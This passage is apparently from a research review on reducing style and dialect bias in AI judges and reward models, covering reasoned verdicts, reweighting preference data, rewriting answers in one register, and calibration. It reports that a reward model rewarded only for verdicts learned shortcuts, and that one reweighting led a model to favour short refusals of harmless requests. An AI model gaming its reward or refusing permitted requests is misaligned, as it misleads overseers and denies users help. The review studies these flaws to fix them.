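When the model rated tweets one at a time, the effect of dialect shrank for about half of the twelve traits and grew for others. The paper gives conflicting lists of which traits improved. In side-by-side ratings, the effect shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The training targets came from single-tweet ratings, which may be why the training didn't carry over to comparisons.

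Some of the apparent growth could come from the measure. This version of Cohen's d also rises when the score differences become more consistent, so it can grow even while the average gap between the dialects shrinks.

The researchers also tried asking the model to be fair. This sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, including in side-by-side ratings, but the results depended more on the exact prompt and varied between runs.

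### Rewarding the right reasons

A reward model can pick the right answer because it is longer or sounds better. Chen and colleagues designed RightDiff to make that less likely. The model lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material ones into criteria, applies them to both answers and gives a verdict. Length, decorative formatting and filler count as immaterial unless the user asked for them.

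The researchers first trained the model on 50,000 worked examples. A larger model wrote the criteria in these examples from the list of differences, without access to the full answers, so that it couldn't easily tailor them to an answer it already favored. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that multiplied two scores, one for the correct verdict and one for how well the stated reasons matched reference reasons. So a wrong verdict received no reward, however good the reasons.

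| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) | Right verdicts with unsupported reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Plus reward for the verdict alone | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Plus reward for verdict and reasons | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

Rewarding the model only for its verdict improved its score on RewardBench but lowered it on RM-Bench, where the wrong answer can have the better style, apparently because the model had learned more shortcuts. Rewarding it for its reasons as well improved both scores.

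The method requires extra training data and a longer output for every judgment. The RM-Bench figure is an average over easy, normal and hard pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from resisting style. A list of reasons can still hide a preference for register. A judge could describe formal wording as "more precise terminology" and count it as a material difference, which would sometimes be correct.

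### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues kept the existing preference data but changed how much each pair counted. For every pair, they estimated its susceptibility, meaning how giving the pair more weight would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then calculated weights that should reduce errors on hard pairs and increase them on easy ones, and retrained the model. The weight of pair $j$ is

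$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha s_j,$$

where $s_j$ measures how far the pair pushes the model in the desired direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and the researchers swapped the winner and loser in those pairs.

The experiments tested a broad target that covered all subjects together and a finer one that treated five subject areas separately. They used RewardBench 2 to check general quality.

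| Training data | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | RewardBench 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
| Broad target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 73.1 |

By the earlier calculation, the broad target cut $b$ from about 1.2 to 0.5 and barely changed $c$, which went from 0.9 to 0.8. But for harmless requests that sound harmful, accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

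The researchers traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The new weights had reduced the influence of these pairs, apparently in part because the winner was much longer. Length was a valid clue in these pairs, since helpful answers are usually longer than refusals. Restoring the pairs' normal weight cut the loss from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on hard pairs.

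Equal scores on easy and hard pairs don't show that a model ignores style. On chat questions, the reweighted model scored about 66% on both kinds of pair, but 74% when the two answers had the same style. If it ignored style, it should have scored about 74% on all three. It may now favour elaborate answers in some comparisons and plain ones in others, although the plainer versions may also leave out useful information.

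Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids retraining by identifying features inside a reward model that respond to style and suppressing them while the model scores answers. This raised hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models and preserved their overall performance.

### Rewriting every answer in one register

A judge can't reward prestigious-sounding language if every answer is written in the same style. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) tested this on 220 competition maths problems in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*. Several models answered each problem. For each distinct answer, a language model rewrote one solution into plain prose, with instructions to keep the length, reasoning, equations and final answer. The models that had produced the solutions then acted as judges, each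 picking one answer as correct.

Accuracy was higher than with the original solutions in eight of the twelve settings, the same in one and lower in three. The changes ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 2.8, and the average was a gain of about 1.4. The solutions differed in formatting and style, but not specifically in prestige, so the result may not apply to dialect or formality.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that rewriting student solutions in a standard format hardly helped an AI judge grade them. Of 72 solutions the judge had misgraded by at least two points, it still misgraded 88.9% by that much after the rewriting. The judge seems to have had trouble following the students' reasoning, which the rewriting was meant to preserve.

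A rewriter can also change the answer. It might improve it by correcting an arithmetic slip, supplying a missing step or replacing "takes up more room" with "is less dense", which names the relevant physical quantity. It could also weaken a right answer. In African American English (AAE), "he be checking the valve" means that he checks it regularly, so a rewriter that produces "he is checking the valve" has changed the claim. Models make more mistakes on problems in AAE, so the rewriter may misread the answers where rewriting is most needed.

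Suppose a wrong answer in prestigious wording competes with a right answer in plain wording. If correctness adds $c$ points to a score and prestigious wording adds $b$, the right answer leads by $c-b$. Rewriting both answers in the same style removes $b$, but if it also improves the wrong answer by $e$ points more than the right one, the lead becomes $c-e$. Rewriting therefore helps only if $e$ is smaller than $b$. If both answers were already in the same style, there is no wording advantage to remove, and any repair to the wrong answer makes the judge's task harder.

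Developers can estimate how often rewriting changes an answer's correctness by planting known errors in answers and counting how many remain afterward. They should also check that correct answers stay correct. Even a perfect rewriter adds a model call for each answer and prevents the judge from assessing style when the user cares about it.

### Correcting by the right amount

A judge that has learned to distrust formal wording might mark down an explanation of why ice floats for using the word "density", although the word makes the explanation more precise. Tests should therefore include correct answers that are formal or need technical terms, as well as wrong answers in prestigious-sounding language.

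*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) leaves the judge unchanged and corrects its confidence afterwards. The size of the correction is based on human preferences and is set separately for different groups of comparisons and levels of confidence. For register, a group could be all comparisons in which the first answer is more formal. If the judge gives that answer an 80% chance of winning but people prefer it only 70% of the time, the method lowers the 80% towards 70%. The method reduced known biases and improved the judge's performance on five datasets, but it needs human preferences for each group and would reproduce any prejudice in them.

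### Does a fix for one feature help with others?

Training a detector on some biases often doesn't help with others. Yin and colleagues tested a separate bias detector that its developers had fine-tuned on four biases, including length and answer order. Its advice made the judge less accurate in five of nine cases involving biases it hadn't been trained on, which were scholarly wording, confident wording and formatting. Self-critique improved accuracy in all nine, but the prompts told the judge which bias to look for. When Claude had to look for any systematic bias, its accuracy on the scholarly set rose only from 78.8% to 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when the prompt named the bias.

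Length and formatting may need separate fixes, even though longer answers often have more formatting. Wang and colleagues' broad target gave less weight to pairs in which the winning answer had more lists or headings. But this pattern almost disappeared among pairs of similar length, so the target mostly corrected for length.

The same weights did carry over to other Gemma 2 models, raising hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model and 13.6 in a larger one. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised it by only 2.8 points.

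Register may be harder to remove than formatting because it is more closely tied to meaning. Deleting bold type doesn't change what a sentence claims, but replacing a technical term or a hedge might. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar problem with reward models that favour the writing style of particular language models. That preference is tied to content and varies with the prompt, so a simple correction applied everywhere can't remove it.

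Bharadwaj and colleagues used training to reduce the preference for jargon, and Kondapally and colleagues used it to reduce differences in how dialects are judged, but neither group tested whether the training changed the effect of formality or complex syntax. Researchers could find out by training a judge on answers with the same content that differ in some features of prestigious-sounding language, then testing it on the features they left out.
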